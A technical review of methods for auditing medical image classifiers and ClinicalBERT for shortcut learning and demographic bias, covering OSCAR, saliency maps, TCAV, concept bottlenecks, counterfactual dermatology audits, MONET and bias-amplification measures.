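*D*, *S* and *R* are the rankings of the disease, sex and reference models. Suppose the disease and sex models have a correlation of 0.4, which might look suspicious. If the reference model has a correlation of 0.8 with the disease model and 0.5 with the sex model, the numerator is 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0. The disease and sex models agree only because all three models concentrate on the same parts of the body. If the disease model instead has a correlation of 0.8 with the sex model and 0.4 with the reference model, and the sex and reference models still have a correlation of 0.5, the partial correlation is 0.76, which suggests a shortcut.

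The team tested OSCAR on chest X-rays from CheXpert with an extreme planted bias. Women supplied 99.5% of the training images with pleural effusion, and men supplied 99.5% of those without it. The partial correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for one type of network and 0.76 to 0.80 for another. It was 0.89 for brain scans, where nearly all the training scans with Alzheimer's disease came from men.

A useful audit method should also give a low reading when there is no shortcut. As the team made the X-ray training data more balanced, accuracy in the worst-off group rose and the partial correlation fell toward zero. A simple classifier could still recognize sex from the features of the first type of network almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.91 on balanced data compared with 0.92 under the extreme bias. OSCAR therefore responded to a change in how much the network used sex, which a test of whether its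 features encoded sex would have missed.

OSCAR also shows which regions contribute most to the correlation. In brain scans, these were regions that plausibly differ in shape between the sexes. In X-rays, they were spread across the image, possibly because breast tissue casts a wide shadow. Turning down the X-ray networks' response to these regions helped little. Accuracy in the worst-off group rose from 26% to 30% for one network and fell from 35% to 33% for the other. The same repair raised it from 21% to 75% in one network trained on photographs of faces.

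The evidence is still correlational, and bias is easy to detect in a model trained on data in which sex predicts effusion 99.5% of the time. OSCAR's significance test also shuffles regions as if they were independent, but neighboring regions in a blurry heat map have similar values, so its *p*-values are probably too small. The auditor has to know which attribute to suspect, have the training data and train two more models. The images must be roughly aligned, so that the same region shows the same part of the body in every patient.

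### Several shortcuts in one dataset

A single ranking for the whole dataset can hide a shortcut that the model uses for only some patients. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) therefore calculate the partial correlation separately for each image. This gives every image a map of the regions that support the shortcut and another of the regions that support the proper task. An algorithm then sorts these pairs of maps into recurring patterns, usually eight, which the paper calls shortcut groups.

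The five test datasets, again with planted biases, included chest X-rays, images of skin lesions and microscope images of lymph nodes. In the X-rays, the shortcut patterns centered on the breast shadow or the area below the lungs, while the task patterns covered the lungs. Some patterns applied almost entirely to women and others to men.

The patterns helped find errors. The team measured the error rate for each pattern on half of the test images and used these rates to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest 20% of images contained well over 20% of the errors in every dataset. An auditor with time to review only a few hundred images could start with those. But this requires knowing the correct diagnoses for the first half, and someone still has to look at the images and work out what the pattern means.

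The team covered these regions to check whether the networks used them. In X-rays, covering the shortcut regions usually narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst of the four groups defined by sex and disease, by up to 12 percentage points. In the lymph-node images, covering them widened the gap by 4 to 10 points and reduced accuracy. The planted shortcut in those images was the medical center, which probably affects staining and color across the whole image, so covering part of the image cannot remove it.

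Changing the network's internal response worked better. In one X-ray network, weakening the response to shortcut regions and strengthening the response to task regions narrowed a 37-point gap by 13 points and raised accuracy by 3 points. The same change left the gap almost unchanged in another type of network.

These methods define a region by its position, which doesn't suit a cue that appears in different places from image to image, such as a ruler beside a mole. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, instead use software that outlines and names the parts of each picture, then average the attribution for each name. When they put watermarks in random corners of zebra photographs, "watermark" had the highest average attribution, more than twice that of "mane". The approach has so far been tested on everyday photographs,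 and it can't list a part that the software doesn't recognize.

### Heat maps as error flags

Hospitals might also use heat maps to judge individual results, on the assumption that a result is probably wrong if the map highlights the wrong part of the image. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this assumption in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained two types of network on the NIH chest X-rays and evaluated 303,768 decisions per network across the NIH hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi.

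They scored each heat map by how strongly it concentrated on the chest:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of attribution inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest occupies}}$$

If the chest fills 60% of the image and contains 90% of the attribution, the score is 1.5. A score of 1 means the attribution is spread evenly over the image.

The heat-map score detected errors poorly. Between 47% and 66% of the networks' positive findings were wrong, depending on the network and site. An AUROC of 0.5 means that a score separates right findings from wrong ones no better than chance. The heat-map score had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.54 in five of the six combinations of network and site, and 0.62 in the other. The network's confidence, measured by how far its output was above the threshold, had an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.69.

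Adding the heat-map score to a detector based on confidence never raised its AUROC by as much as 0.011, and in Hanoi it made the detector worse for one network. At the NIH hospital, findings with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong once the team accounted for confidence, but in Hanoi they were more likely to be right. Most of this reversal probably came from differences in the mix of findings at the two sites. A hospital that adopted a rule based on another hospital's heat maps could therefore trust the wrong results.

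These heat maps had passed the randomization test from 2018, so they depended on what the networks had learned. They failed to flag errors because a false alarm usually comes from something in the chest that resembles disease, and the map correctly highlights it. The score would also miss many shortcuts, such as a chest drain, because they lie inside the chest.

In the study, one network detected 42% of cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH hospital, where its threshold was set, but less than 1% at Stanford. It still ranked Stanford's patients well, with an AUROC above 0.82. This result matters for any audit of unequal performance, even though the study compared hospitals rather than groups of patients. Chapagai and colleagues recommend that hospitals use their labeled cases to reset thresholds and confidence scores before using any to check heat maps.

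## Skin-lesion classifiers: audits in clinical concepts

Heat maps work poorly for skin lesions because the signs dermatologists look for, such as dark pigment or a blue-whitish veil, often appear in the same spot. Concept-based methods are meant to tell these signs apart. An auditor can also use them to test whether a classifier relies on things that shouldn't matter, such as a ruler in the picture or the colour of the surrounding skin.

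### How TCAV works

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. It works on a finished network, without retraining:

1. The auditor collects images that show a concept, such as a blue-whitish veil, and a set of random images. In one of the paper's tests, 30 pictures per concept were enough.
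2. The auditor runs both sets through the network and records the activations, which are the numbers that one of its layers produces for each image.
3. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the concept images, is the concept activation vector.
4. The auditor takes images of one class, such as melanoma, and calculates whether the class score would rise or fall if each image's activations moved slightly in that direction.
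5. The TCAV score is the share of images whose class score would rise.

In symbols, the response of image *x* to concept *C* and the TCAV score are

$$S_C(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v_C \qquad\qquad \text{TCAV}_C = \frac{|\{x \in X : S_C(x) > 0\}|}{|X|}$$

Here *f*(*x*) stands for the activations, *h* is the rest of the network (which turns them into a class score), $v_C$ is the concept direction scaled to length 1, and *X* is the set of images in the class.

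Suppose a layer produces only two numbers. They average (5, 6) for images with a veil and (2, 2) for random images, and both sets are equally spread out in every direction. The veil direction then runs from (2, 2) to (5, 6), which is a step of (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) after scaling to length 1. The table shows how the melanoma score of four images responds to movement in this direction.

| Melanoma image | Response to the first number | Response to the second number | Response along the veil direction |
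|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1 | −2 | −1.0 |

The score would rise for three of the four images, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

A TCAV score of 0.5 means no reliance on the concept. A direction unrelated to melanoma is as likely to lower the melanoma score as to raise it, so its TCAV scores average 0.5 over many repetitions. A score near 0 means the concept consistently lowers the class's score. Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields a direction, so a single TCAV score proves little. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with new random images, typically 500 times, and test whether the average differs from 0.5.

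The TCAV score is the fraction of images for which a concept raises the melanoma score, regardless of how much, so a concept that raises every melanoma score by a trivial amount gets a 1. A TCAV score of 0.5 can also result from opposite effects in two patient groups. If a concept raises the melanoma score for everyone in group A and lowers it for everyone in an equally large group B, the TCAV score is 0.5 overall but 1 in group A and 0 in group B. A fairness auditor should therefore calculate the TCAV score separately for each group.

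The paper tested TCAV on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them. The team varied how often the captions were right, then removed the captions to check what each network relied on. TCAV scores closely tracked what the networks actually relied on. By contrast, when 50 people used heat maps to judge whether the caption or the picture mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. TCAV can also use group membership as a concept. In a widely used photograph classifier, the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron".

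### Concept bottleneck models

Developers can also build the concepts into the model. A concept bottleneck model scores an image for each concept and predicts the diagnosis from those scores alone, usually with a simple weighted sum. A hypothetical melanoma model might add 3 points for a veil and 2 for irregular streaks, and subtract 1 for a regular border. Dermatology researchers like these models because they resemble how clinicians examine images, but *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust* notes that they need detailed annotations for training.

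A model can use skin tone even if it isn't on the list of concepts, because the concept scores are exact numbers that can contain more information than their names suggest. Suppose the model gives a veil score of 0.10 to a typical harmless mole on light skin and 0.14 to one on dark skin. A doctor would interpret both as "no veil", but the final sum uses the exact values. Hundreds of such differences together could reveal skin tone quite reliably, even though each one reveals little about the patient.

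Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of leakage in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, using 20,792 photographs of men and women in 200 everyday activities. They defined bias amplification as how much better one can guess a person's gender from the model's predictions than from the true labels, after adding random errors to the labels to make them as inaccurate as the predictions. Bias amplification was 8.7 percentage points for an ordinary network and 8.2 for the concept bottleneck model, although most of the concepts were objects or places.

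The team then deleted the concepts most closely tied to gender and retrained the model, but this didn't make it fairer. They suspect that the retrained model leaked gender through the remaining concepts. Setting the biased concepts to zero without retraining reduced amplification by at most 0.5 points. The best combination kept only each image's strongest concept scores and trained the model against a second one that was trained to predict gender. That reduced amplification to 6.3 points, with an accuracy of 43% compared with 44% for the ordinary network.

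A short list of the top concepts can also misrepresent how the model reaches its prediction. For one photograph of someone frying food, the strongest contributions came from sensible concepts such as a stove and a kitchen. But when Tong, Salaun and colleagues kept only the top 25 contributions, the prediction changed from "frying" to "cooking". The other 307 contributions were each small, but together they were about as large as the top eight. They didn't test medical images, so how much skin tone leaks through the concepts of a melanoma model is still unknown.

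### Generated image pairs and dermatologists

TCAV and concept bottleneck models need a list of concepts in advance. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* by generating counterfactual images and asking dermatologists what had changed. The researchers audited five classifiers: DeepDerm, a reproduction of a famous academic model; ModelDerm, an earlier version of a product approved in Europe; the phone apps Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection; and SIIM-ISIC, a smaller copy of the winner of a 2020 melanoma competition.

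For each classifier, the team trained generators to alter an image so that the classifier's output changed. The altered image had to look real and produce the requested output, and the generator had to be able to turn it back into something close to the original. For each original, the team compared a version classified as benign with one classified as malignant, so that changes the generator makes to every image wouldn't be mistaken for features the classifier uses.

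Two dermatologists then compared the pairs without knowing which version was which. For each classifier, they compared 100 pairs of dermatoscope images and 92 pairs of ordinary photographs. They first described the differences in their own words, and the team later turned these descriptions into a list of options.

Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for all five classifiers, which fits how dermatologists recognize melanoma. But the skin around the lesion often differed too. More visible skin grooves made Scanoma and ModelDerm more likely to predict benign. Hair was usually associated with benign predictions in dermatoscope images but sometimes with malignant ones in ordinary photographs. The published version of the study, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), lists background skin texture and colour balance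 as undesirable features.

The team checked the colour result directly by changing the tint of 20,260 real images. Pinker images got more benign predictions from DeepDerm and more malignant ones from Scanoma, as the generated pairs had suggested. This is strong evidence that colour affects the predictions, because nothing else in the images changed. The team could not run a comparable check for most other attributes, because it had no reliable way to add features such as skin grooves or a pigment network without altering anything else.

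Darker background skin, the most important finding for fairness, was the second most common difference in ordinary photographs and consistently appeared in the malignant versions. It was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin. However, DeGrave and colleagues couldn't tell whether the generator had changed the skin tone or the lighting. They point out that reliance on lighting could also harm patients with dark skin, because camera makers often tune colour for light skin.

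If darker skin does raise the melanoma score, patients with dark skin and harmless moles will get more false alarms at a shared threshold, but the audit didn't measure this. All five classifiers performed poorly on a separate set of 282 images with diverse skin tones, but that set also included rare diseases and probably more difficult lesions. The number of pairs in which an attribute changed is only a rough guide to its importance, since a dermatologist may overlook a subtle change that strongly affects the classifier.

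In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024) describe a similar approach at Google, in which experts from several disciplines interpret the generated images.

### MONET: scoring images for concepts

DeGrave's dermatologists needed about half an hour for every 20 pairs. Kim, Gadgil and colleagues (2024) automated the labelling of concepts in *Transparent medical image AI via an image–text foundation model grounded in medical literature*. They trained their model, MONET, on 105,550 skin images and the accompanying text from medical articles and textbooks. It learned to place each image close to its own text and far from other texts in a shared space. It can then score a new image for any concept by measuring how close the image is to a phrase such as "purple pen".

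MONET's scores are useful but imperfect, with an average AUROC of 0.77 across 21 concepts that experts had labelled. MONET performed about equally well on light, intermediate and dark skin. This matters because an auditor using a tool that missed redness on dark skin would get biased results. This evaluation covers only MONET, so it doesn't show whether any cancer classifier is fair.

The team used MONET to compare malignant and benign images in ISIC, which then contained over 70,000 images. G-AUDIT's analysis of ISIC depended on recorded attributes such as image size, but MONET can be used to search for features that nobody recorded. The comparison showed that orange stickers were much more common in benign images. Dermatologists had used the stickers as markers mainly on children, who rarely have skin cancer, so a classifier could learn to associate stickers with benign lesions.

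The team's summary, *Toward trustworthy medical AI via leveraging foundation models*, stresses that the relation between concepts and cancer also differed between sources. Red images often showed benign lesions in Vienna's data but malignant ones in Barcelona's. A classifier trained on the Vienna images had an AUROC of 0.89 there and 0.71 in Barcelona. To investigate the errors, the team sorted the Barcelona images into visually similar clusters and compared the concepts in high-error and low-error clusters. In one reddish cluster, the classifier called 55 of 74 malignant lesions benign, as one would expect if it had learned from the Vienna images to associate redness with benign lesions.

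This audit compares hospitals, not skin tones. It shows which concepts correlate with errors but does not test whether changing those concepts makes the errors disappear. The team tested the cluster method on classifiers with a planted bias, such as one trained on malignant lesions with a crust and benign lesions without one. MONET ranked the planted concept first in 59% of runs and among the top three in 89%.

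Those figures are inflated because each run had about 20 high-error clusters, and a match in any of them counted as a success. If each cluster's list were drawn at random from 48 concepts, the planted concept would still rank first in at least one cluster in about 34% of runs and in the top three in about 72%. An image-and-text model without specialized dermatology training scored 27% and 66%, no better than these random lists. MONET does add information, but an auditor should treat its lists as suggestions to test. *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models* (2026) describes MONET as primarily a tool for research settings.

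### Tracing artefacts to the training images

Rulers, plasters and pen marks in images can seriously mislead skin-lesion classifiers. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which surgical pen marks raised the false positive rate of a certified melanoma network from 16% to 54%. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for finding such artefacts, tracing them to the training images and reducing a network's reliance on them.

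They first look for unusual patterns in what a network relies on. For every melanoma image, they calculate how much each internal feature contributed to the prediction, then group images with similar contributions. An expert examines any group that stands out. For a network trained on ISIC 2019, one group contained images with rulers. Grouping ordinary heat maps didn't reveal this group, probably because the ruler is in a different place in each picture.

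The team then fits a concept direction to the known ruler images, as in TCAV, and uses it to score all the other images:

$$s(x) = v_C \cdot f(x)$$

With the direction from the earlier two-number example, an image with activations (5, 6) scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.8, and one with (2, 2) scores 2.8. A person checks the highest-scoring images, corrects their labels and refits the direction. In the skin images, this process found rulers that the existing labels had missed. It also gives an auditor the images from which the network may have learned its shortcut, which TCAV alone doesn't provide.

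Developers can reduce this reliance by retraining the network with a penalty for responding to the artefact's direction, or by removing that direction from the activations without retraining. Pahde and colleagues report that such methods reduced the biases they studied, which also included reliance on pacemakers in chest X-rays and on noise in heart recordings.

The results concern only artefacts, and the authors didn't check whether these affect some patient groups more than others. But they warn that a network may represent colours that indicate disease together with natural skin tone. Removing a colour direction could therefore also remove useful signs of melanoma, and might do so more for some skin tones than others.

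### Audits of classifiers with known targets

An auditor who finds a suspicious concept still needs to know whether the audit method works. Researchers had tested heat maps on networks with planted tags and stripes, but these cues are much simpler than the signs of melanoma. Rahman and colleagues instead tested audit methods on classifiers they had trained to detect a particular clinical concept.

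The concepts came from the 7-point checklist of signs that doctors look for through a dermatoscope. The team trained an image generator on ISIC 2020 with a separate control for each sign. To audit a classifier, they moved one control from 0 to 1, kept the other six and the random starting noise fixed, and measured how much the classifier's output changed. They did this from four starting points. Two were based on real benign and malignant images, and the other two were more extreme versions of these.

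The team first had to correct the generator's colours. In one test, between 78% and 85% of its images had colours outside the normal range of real ones, and the correction reduced this to between 7% and 13%. A separate model then scored the generated images for all seven signs. Four knobs worked, meaning that each raised its own sign more than any other knob did. These were the knobs for pigment network (a mesh of brown lines), blood vessels, pigmentation, and regression (areas where the lesion has faded).

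Even these four knobs changed other signs. The pigmentation knob raised pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations but the blue-whitish veil by 7.2. The blood-vessel knob weakened the pigment network. A classifier's response to a knob therefore reflects everything the knob changes.

#### A confounded control

Each positive control was a classifier trained to distinguish images with high scores for one sign from images with low scores. The negative control was trained on randomly shuffled melanoma labels. Before running the audit, the team wrote down a rule for passing. For every positive control, the correct knob had to have the largest significant effect from at least three of the four starting points. The negative control's largest effect had to be less than a quarter of what was typical for the melanoma classifiers.

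The audit failed because it identified the veil control from none of the four starting points, although it identified the pigmentation control from all four. The veil control was at fault. Strong veils were rare, with only 41 of 33,126 images scoring 0.5 or more, so the "high" and "low" images hardly differed in veil (by 0.33 standard deviations). They differed a lot in blood vessels (1.22) and, in the opposite direction, pigment network (1.12). The control had learned to detect these other signs, and the audit correctly showed that it responded strongly to blood vessels.

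TCAV passed the same veil control, but only because its example images of veils were chosen using the same scores as the control's labels, so both contained the same mixture of signs.

The team then built better controls by pairing each high-scoring image with a low-scoring one that had the same diagnosis and similar scores for the other six signs. Paired images now differed by 2.1 to 4.2 standard deviations in the chosen sign and by at most 0.16 in any other. The team trained four controls for each of the four working knobs, 16 in all.

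| Method | Matched controls identified | Agreement between retrained copies of a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual audit | 16 of 16 | 0.88 |
| TCAV, the team's version | 11 of 16 | 0.32 |
| TCAV, a public software library with default settings | 0 of 3 | 0.21 |
| Regression on concept scores | 16 of 16 | 0.98 |

The last column is the average rank correlation between the results for classifiers with the same design but different random starts.

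TCAV identified 11 of the 12 controls built on ResNet-50 but none of the four built on a vision transformer, a different type of network. Rahman and colleagues attribute part of TCAV's weakness to the last layers of ResNet-50 and another network, where the score responds to the activations in the same way for every image. The TCAV score for those layers can therefore only be 0 or 1, as it would be in the earlier example if all four rows of the table were identical. This doesn't explain the failures on the transformers, which may have another cause.

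The 16 controls are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the same model supplied the scores for both the knobs and the controls, and a shared mistake could have made them agree. The team therefore repeated the test with scores from a second model. The audit identified all 12 controls for three of the signs, but the fourth sign, regression, yielded only 37 matched pairs, below the team's minimum of 50. Both scoring models had learned from the same expert-labelled images, so they may still share some mistakes.

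The regression on concept scores relates a classifier's output on unaltered real images to the signs in those images. It did as well as the counterfactual audit on the controls because matching had removed most of the correlations that usually distort its results. The two methods gave different results on the six melanoma classifiers that the team compared. The regression ranked blood vessels first, but the counterfactual audit showed the largest effects for pigmentation and fading. A method can therefore pass every control and give very consistent results but still be wrong about a real classifier.

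#### Significant effects from shuffled labels

The negative control's effect was 2% of the typical effect for the melanoma classifiers, below the limit of 25%. But it passed mainly because its outputs barely varied. When the team divided each effect by the normal spread of that classifier's outputs, the figure rose to 47%.

The team then trained 17 more classifiers on shuffled labels, so there was no true link between image and diagnosis to learn. Even so, 13% of the tests on all 18 classifiers found that a knob had a significant positive effect, and the original rule for positive controls would have accepted four of the classifiers as pigmentation detectors. The effects were real, but almost any network responds to a change in its input, and a significance test based on many generated images detects even a small, consistent response. Such a response doesn't show that the network learned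 the concept as a sign of melanoma.

A better measure compares the correct knob with the strongest of the others and adjusts for the scale of the outputs:

$$m = \frac{\Delta_{\text{target}} - \max \Delta_{\text{other}}}{SD}$$

Δ is the change in output when a knob goes from 0 to 1, and *SD* is the standard deviation of the classifier's outputs on real images. If the correct knob changes the output by 6, the next strongest by 2, and the standard deviation is 2, the margin is 2. In a shuffled-label classifier with effects of 0.10 and 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.12, the correct knob also has the largest effect, but the margin is only 0.17. In the study, this margin separated 23 of 24 matched controls for pigment network, blood vessels and pigmentation from every shuffled-label classifier. It did not separate them for regression, where the margins were close to zero. The team chose this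 measure after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

The melanoma classifiers responded to the pigmentation knob about four times as strongly as the average classifier trained on shuffled labels. The response was positive in all 15 classifiers trained on ISIC 2020 and all six trained on HAM10000. In the ISIC group, the log-odds rose by an average of 3.12, enough to raise a melanoma score from 10% to about 72%.

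Part of this increase came from colour. In the six classifiers the team analysed in detail, the colour changes caused by the pigmentation knob contributed about as much as the change in pigmentation itself. Darker images also raised the melanoma score, which agrees with DeGrave's result. But the team measured the average colour of the whole picture, so a darker lesion, darker skin and dimmer light could all have the same effect.

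### Building controls for skin tone

Rahman and colleagues tested signs of disease rather than groups of patients, so their 16 successes don't show that a counterfactual audit can detect reliance on skin tone. An auditor would need new controls to show that. A positive control could be a classifier trained to tell dark skin from light, using pairs of images with the same diagnosis, similar lesions and the same clinic and camera.

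Without the matching, the veil problem would probably return. If nearly all the images of dark skin came from one dimly lit clinic, a classifier trained to recognize dark skin might learn to recognize the lighting instead. A good audit would then fail the test because it correctly identified the lighting, while TCAV might pass if its examples of dark skin came from the same clinic.

Matching also requires a lot of data. The clinical concept of regression had too few matched pairs even in a training set of 4,518 images, and ISIC does not systematically record skin tone. For many datasets, an auditor would have to collect more images of dark skin before matching on skin tone.

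The auditor should check the generator too, by measuring lesion colour, lighting and skin tone separately in the generated images and asking dermatologists whether the lesion still looks the same. The auditor would also need to run the audit on many classifiers trained on shuffled labels, because with only 18 the smallest possible *p*-value is 1 in 19, or 0.053, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

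Even a reliable test of whether a classifier uses a concept can't replace comparing error rates across groups. A classifier with a TCAV score of 0.5 for skin tone may still miss more melanomas on dark skin if its training data contained few such cases, as in the G-AUDIT example.

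## ClinicalBERT: does a model add to the bias in its data?

When a model treats groups of patients differently, the difference may already have been in its training data, or the model may have added to it. Better data should help in the first case, but in the second, developers also have to change how they train or use the model. According to a 2026 audit, most of the bias in ClinicalBERT, a language model trained on the hospital notes in MIMIC-III, came from the model itself. Checking this requires a measure of how much the model amplifies bias and some idea of why.

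### Measuring amplification

Suppose men make up 60% of the patients with a certain diagnosis in the training data, and women 40%. The model's diagnoses could relate to this split in four ways.

| Relation to the data | Men | Women | Change in men's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | 70% | 30% | +10 points |
| Reproduction | 60% | 40% | 0 |
| Dampening | 55% | 45% | −5 points |
| Reversal | 45% | 55% | −15 points |

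The last column is the measure that Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Men Also Like Shopping*. For an output *o*, such as a diagnosis, and a group *g*, they define a bias score as the group's share of all cases with that output:

$$b(o,g) = \frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g'} c(o,g')}$$

Here *c* is the number of cases. They calculate the score in the training data and again in the predictions, then average the change over all combinations in which the group has more than an equal share in the training data. Their own test used photographs of everyday activities. Women were about two thirds of the people cooking in the training images but 84% in the predictions. Across 212 activities, the average increase was 5 percentage points.

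Wang and Russakovsky (2021) show in *Directional Bias Amplification* that this measure can go wrong when the groups differ in size. Put in medical terms, their example is a dataset of 90 men and 30 women in which 30 men and 20 women have a disease. The measure links the disease to men because they are 60% of the cases, although the disease affects a third of the men and two thirds of the women. A model that diagnoses every woman and no man exaggerates the disease's real link to women, but the measure gives −0.6 because men make up 60% of the cases and none of the diagnoses.

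Wang and Russakovsky compare the rates within each group instead:

$$\text{BiasAmp}_{A \to T} = \frac{1}{|A||T|} \sum_{a,t} \bigl[y_{at}\Delta_{at} - (1-y_{at})\Delta_{at}\bigr]$$

$$\Delta_{at} = P(\hat T_t = 1 \mid A_a = 1) - P(T_t = 1 \mid A_a = 1)$$

*A* is the set of groups, *T* is the set of diagnoses, and Δ is the predicted rate minus the recorded rate. *y* is 1 if the diagnosis is more common in that group than overall, and 0 otherwise. A rise therefore counts as amplification in a group with a high rate, as does a fall in a group with a low rate. The model that diagnoses only women now scores +0.33.

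With two groups and one diagnosis, the score is half the change in the gap. In the earlier heart-attack example, with recorded rates of 30% for men and 20% for women, the amplified predictions of 34% and 16% score +0.04. Predictions of 26% and 24% dampen the gap and score −0.04, while predictions of 22% and 28% reverse it and score −0.08. *OxonFair* (2024), the paper on a fairness toolkit, describes a negative score as a reversal, but it can also mean dampening, so an auditor has to check the predicted rates to tell which occurred.

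The arrow in the formula means that the group influences the diagnosis. A second version reverses the arrow, for models that also predict the group. Separating the two versions can change where an auditor looks for the fault. In Zhao's photographs, men's share of the people with keyboards rose from 70% to 83%. Wang and Russakovsky found that the model detected keyboards too rarely in pictures of men, but too often labeled people with keyboards as men. When they moved the threshold for "man" so that the model predicted as many men as the data contained, the average amplification on this dataset fell from 0.040 to 0.001.

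Both measures miss bias that a model adds to balanced data. If half the men and half the women have a disease, and the model predicts it for 60% of men and 40% of women, both measures give zero. *DPA* (2024) proposes a measure for such cases, in which a second model predicts the diagnosis from the group. A zero also doesn't mean that a model is fair. The care-management score could have matched its spending data perfectly and still underestimated Black patients' needs.

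### Two mechanisms

In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) studied a simpler form of amplification, in which a model predicts one class more often than it occurs. Some of this is unavoidable. If 70% of patients have a disease and the inputs contain almost no information about which patients have it, the most accurate rule is to diagnose everyone.

The same thing can happen between groups. Suppose a disease affects 70% of men and 30% of women, and a model has little information about its patients except their sex. Its risk estimates of 70% and 30% reproduce the data, but with a threshold of 50% it flags every man and no woman. An auditor should therefore check the estimated risks as well as the final decisions.

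The avoidable part comes from weak features, which are only loosely related to the outcome. When data are limited, gradient descent, the usual training method, tends to give these features too much weight. The resulting errors roughly cancel out if equal numbers of weak features point towards disease and towards health, but if most point towards disease, the errors add up and the model predicts disease too often. Leino and colleagues demonstrated this with two equally common classes, one strong feature for each class, and 1,000 weak features that all pointed to the same class. The model predicted that class 74% of the time.

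Their remedy uses feature attribution. They measure each feature's average influence on the output, keep the most influential features for each class and drop the rest. They choose the cut-offs that reduce the skew most without lowering accuracy on the training data. In a prostate dataset, the larger class made up 51% of the cases but 98% of the original model's predictions. Feature selection cut this excess from 47 to 10 percentage points and raised accuracy from 53% to 90%. In a colon dataset, it reduced the excess only from 23.1 to 22.6 points. Attribution located a cause of amplification, and removing the features confirmed it, but the study didn't compare groups of patients.

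In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) compared two artificial groups. They turned some everyday pictures into negatives, which a network could easily distinguish from the rest, and varied how well the group predicted the class. The networks amplified the bias when the link between group and class was of intermediate strength. There was no bias to amplify when the group was unrelated to the class, and the bias was already at its maximum when the group determined the class.

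To find out why, the team overlaid a picture showing the class with one showing the group, and varied how visible each was. The networks dampened the bias when the group was harder to see than the class, and amplified it when the group was easier to see. The amplification grew as the class faded. It was strongest early in training, when the networks had learned the easy cue but not yet the difficult one.

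This means subgroup separability also matters for amplification. A model can identify sex almost perfectly from a chest X-ray, so it would probably amplify bias in a diagnosis that is hard to see there. Hall and colleagues didn't test this, since all their pictures were of clothes, animals and other everyday things.

The medical evidence is thinner. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) studies models that outline structures in medical images. The team trained one on equal numbers of patients from each age group, but with labels that had a known age bias. A fairness ratio between the age groups fell to 0.79, just below the conventional limit of 0.8, and the paper calls this amplification. By the usual definition, amplification requires the model's gap to be larger than the gap in the labels it learned from, not just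 larger than the gap of a model trained on better labels.

### The ClinicalBERT audit

BERT, an early language model from Google, learned by guessing hidden words in ordinary text. ClinicalBERT is a version with further training on MIMIC-III notes. Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, tested whether a patient's race and sex change its guesses:

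1. The audit starts with 98 sentences from the notes, such as "The patient requested not to unwrap."
2. It inserts one of eight descriptors, such as "black male" or "asian female", and hides a target word, here "requested".
3. It compares the probability of the target word with its probability in the same sentence about a white man.
4. It checks whether the difference has the same direction as the difference in how often the word appears in the two racial groups' notes.

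For words about behavior and compliance, step 3 uses the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. If "agitated" has a probability of 2% for a white man and 1.5% for a Black man, the difference is log(0.015) − log(0.02) = −0.29.

Soetan reports 32 significant shifts, 21 of which went in the opposite direction to the pattern in the notes. For example, "refused" appeared 15.4 times per 10,000 words in Black patients' notes and 7.8 times in white patients' notes, but the model gave it a lower probability for Black patients. Of the 15 shifts for Black patients, 12 were opposite to the pattern in the notes. Soetan concludes that the bias comes mainly from amplification inside the model, and that rebalancing the training data is therefore unlikely to be enough.

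The first problem is that the audit counts a shift as amplification when it goes in the opposite direction to the difference in the notes, which is usually called a reversal. By this rule, a model that turned a 60:40 split into 45:55 would be amplifying the bias, while one that turned it into 70:30 would only be reflecting it. A reversal can still do harm, but it needs a different explanation.

Only the 11 shifts that agreed with the notes could be real amplification, and the audit didn't check whether they were exaggerated. Its appendix gives the sizes of five of them as differences in log probability. If the logarithms are natural, these differences can be converted into ratios and compared with the notes.

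| Word and group | Rate in the notes, relative to white patients | Probability in the model, relative to white men |
|---|---|---|
| "refusing", Black | 3.6 | 1.08 |
| "compliance", Asian | 1.8 | 1.35 |
| "cooperative", Asian | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| "refused", Asian | 0 | 0.94 |
| "refusing", Hispanic | 0 | 0.99 |

A ratio of 1 means no difference. In four of the five cases, the model's ratio is closer to 1 than the notes' ratio, so the model dampens the difference. In the other case, the two ratios are nearly equal. These figures therefore contain almost no sign of amplification.

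### Counting the contradictions

A count of 21 out of 32 is weak evidence even of reversal. If each shift were equally likely to agree or disagree with the notes, a result at least this lopsided would occur about 11% of the time. That calculation assumes the 32 shifts are independent, which they aren't.

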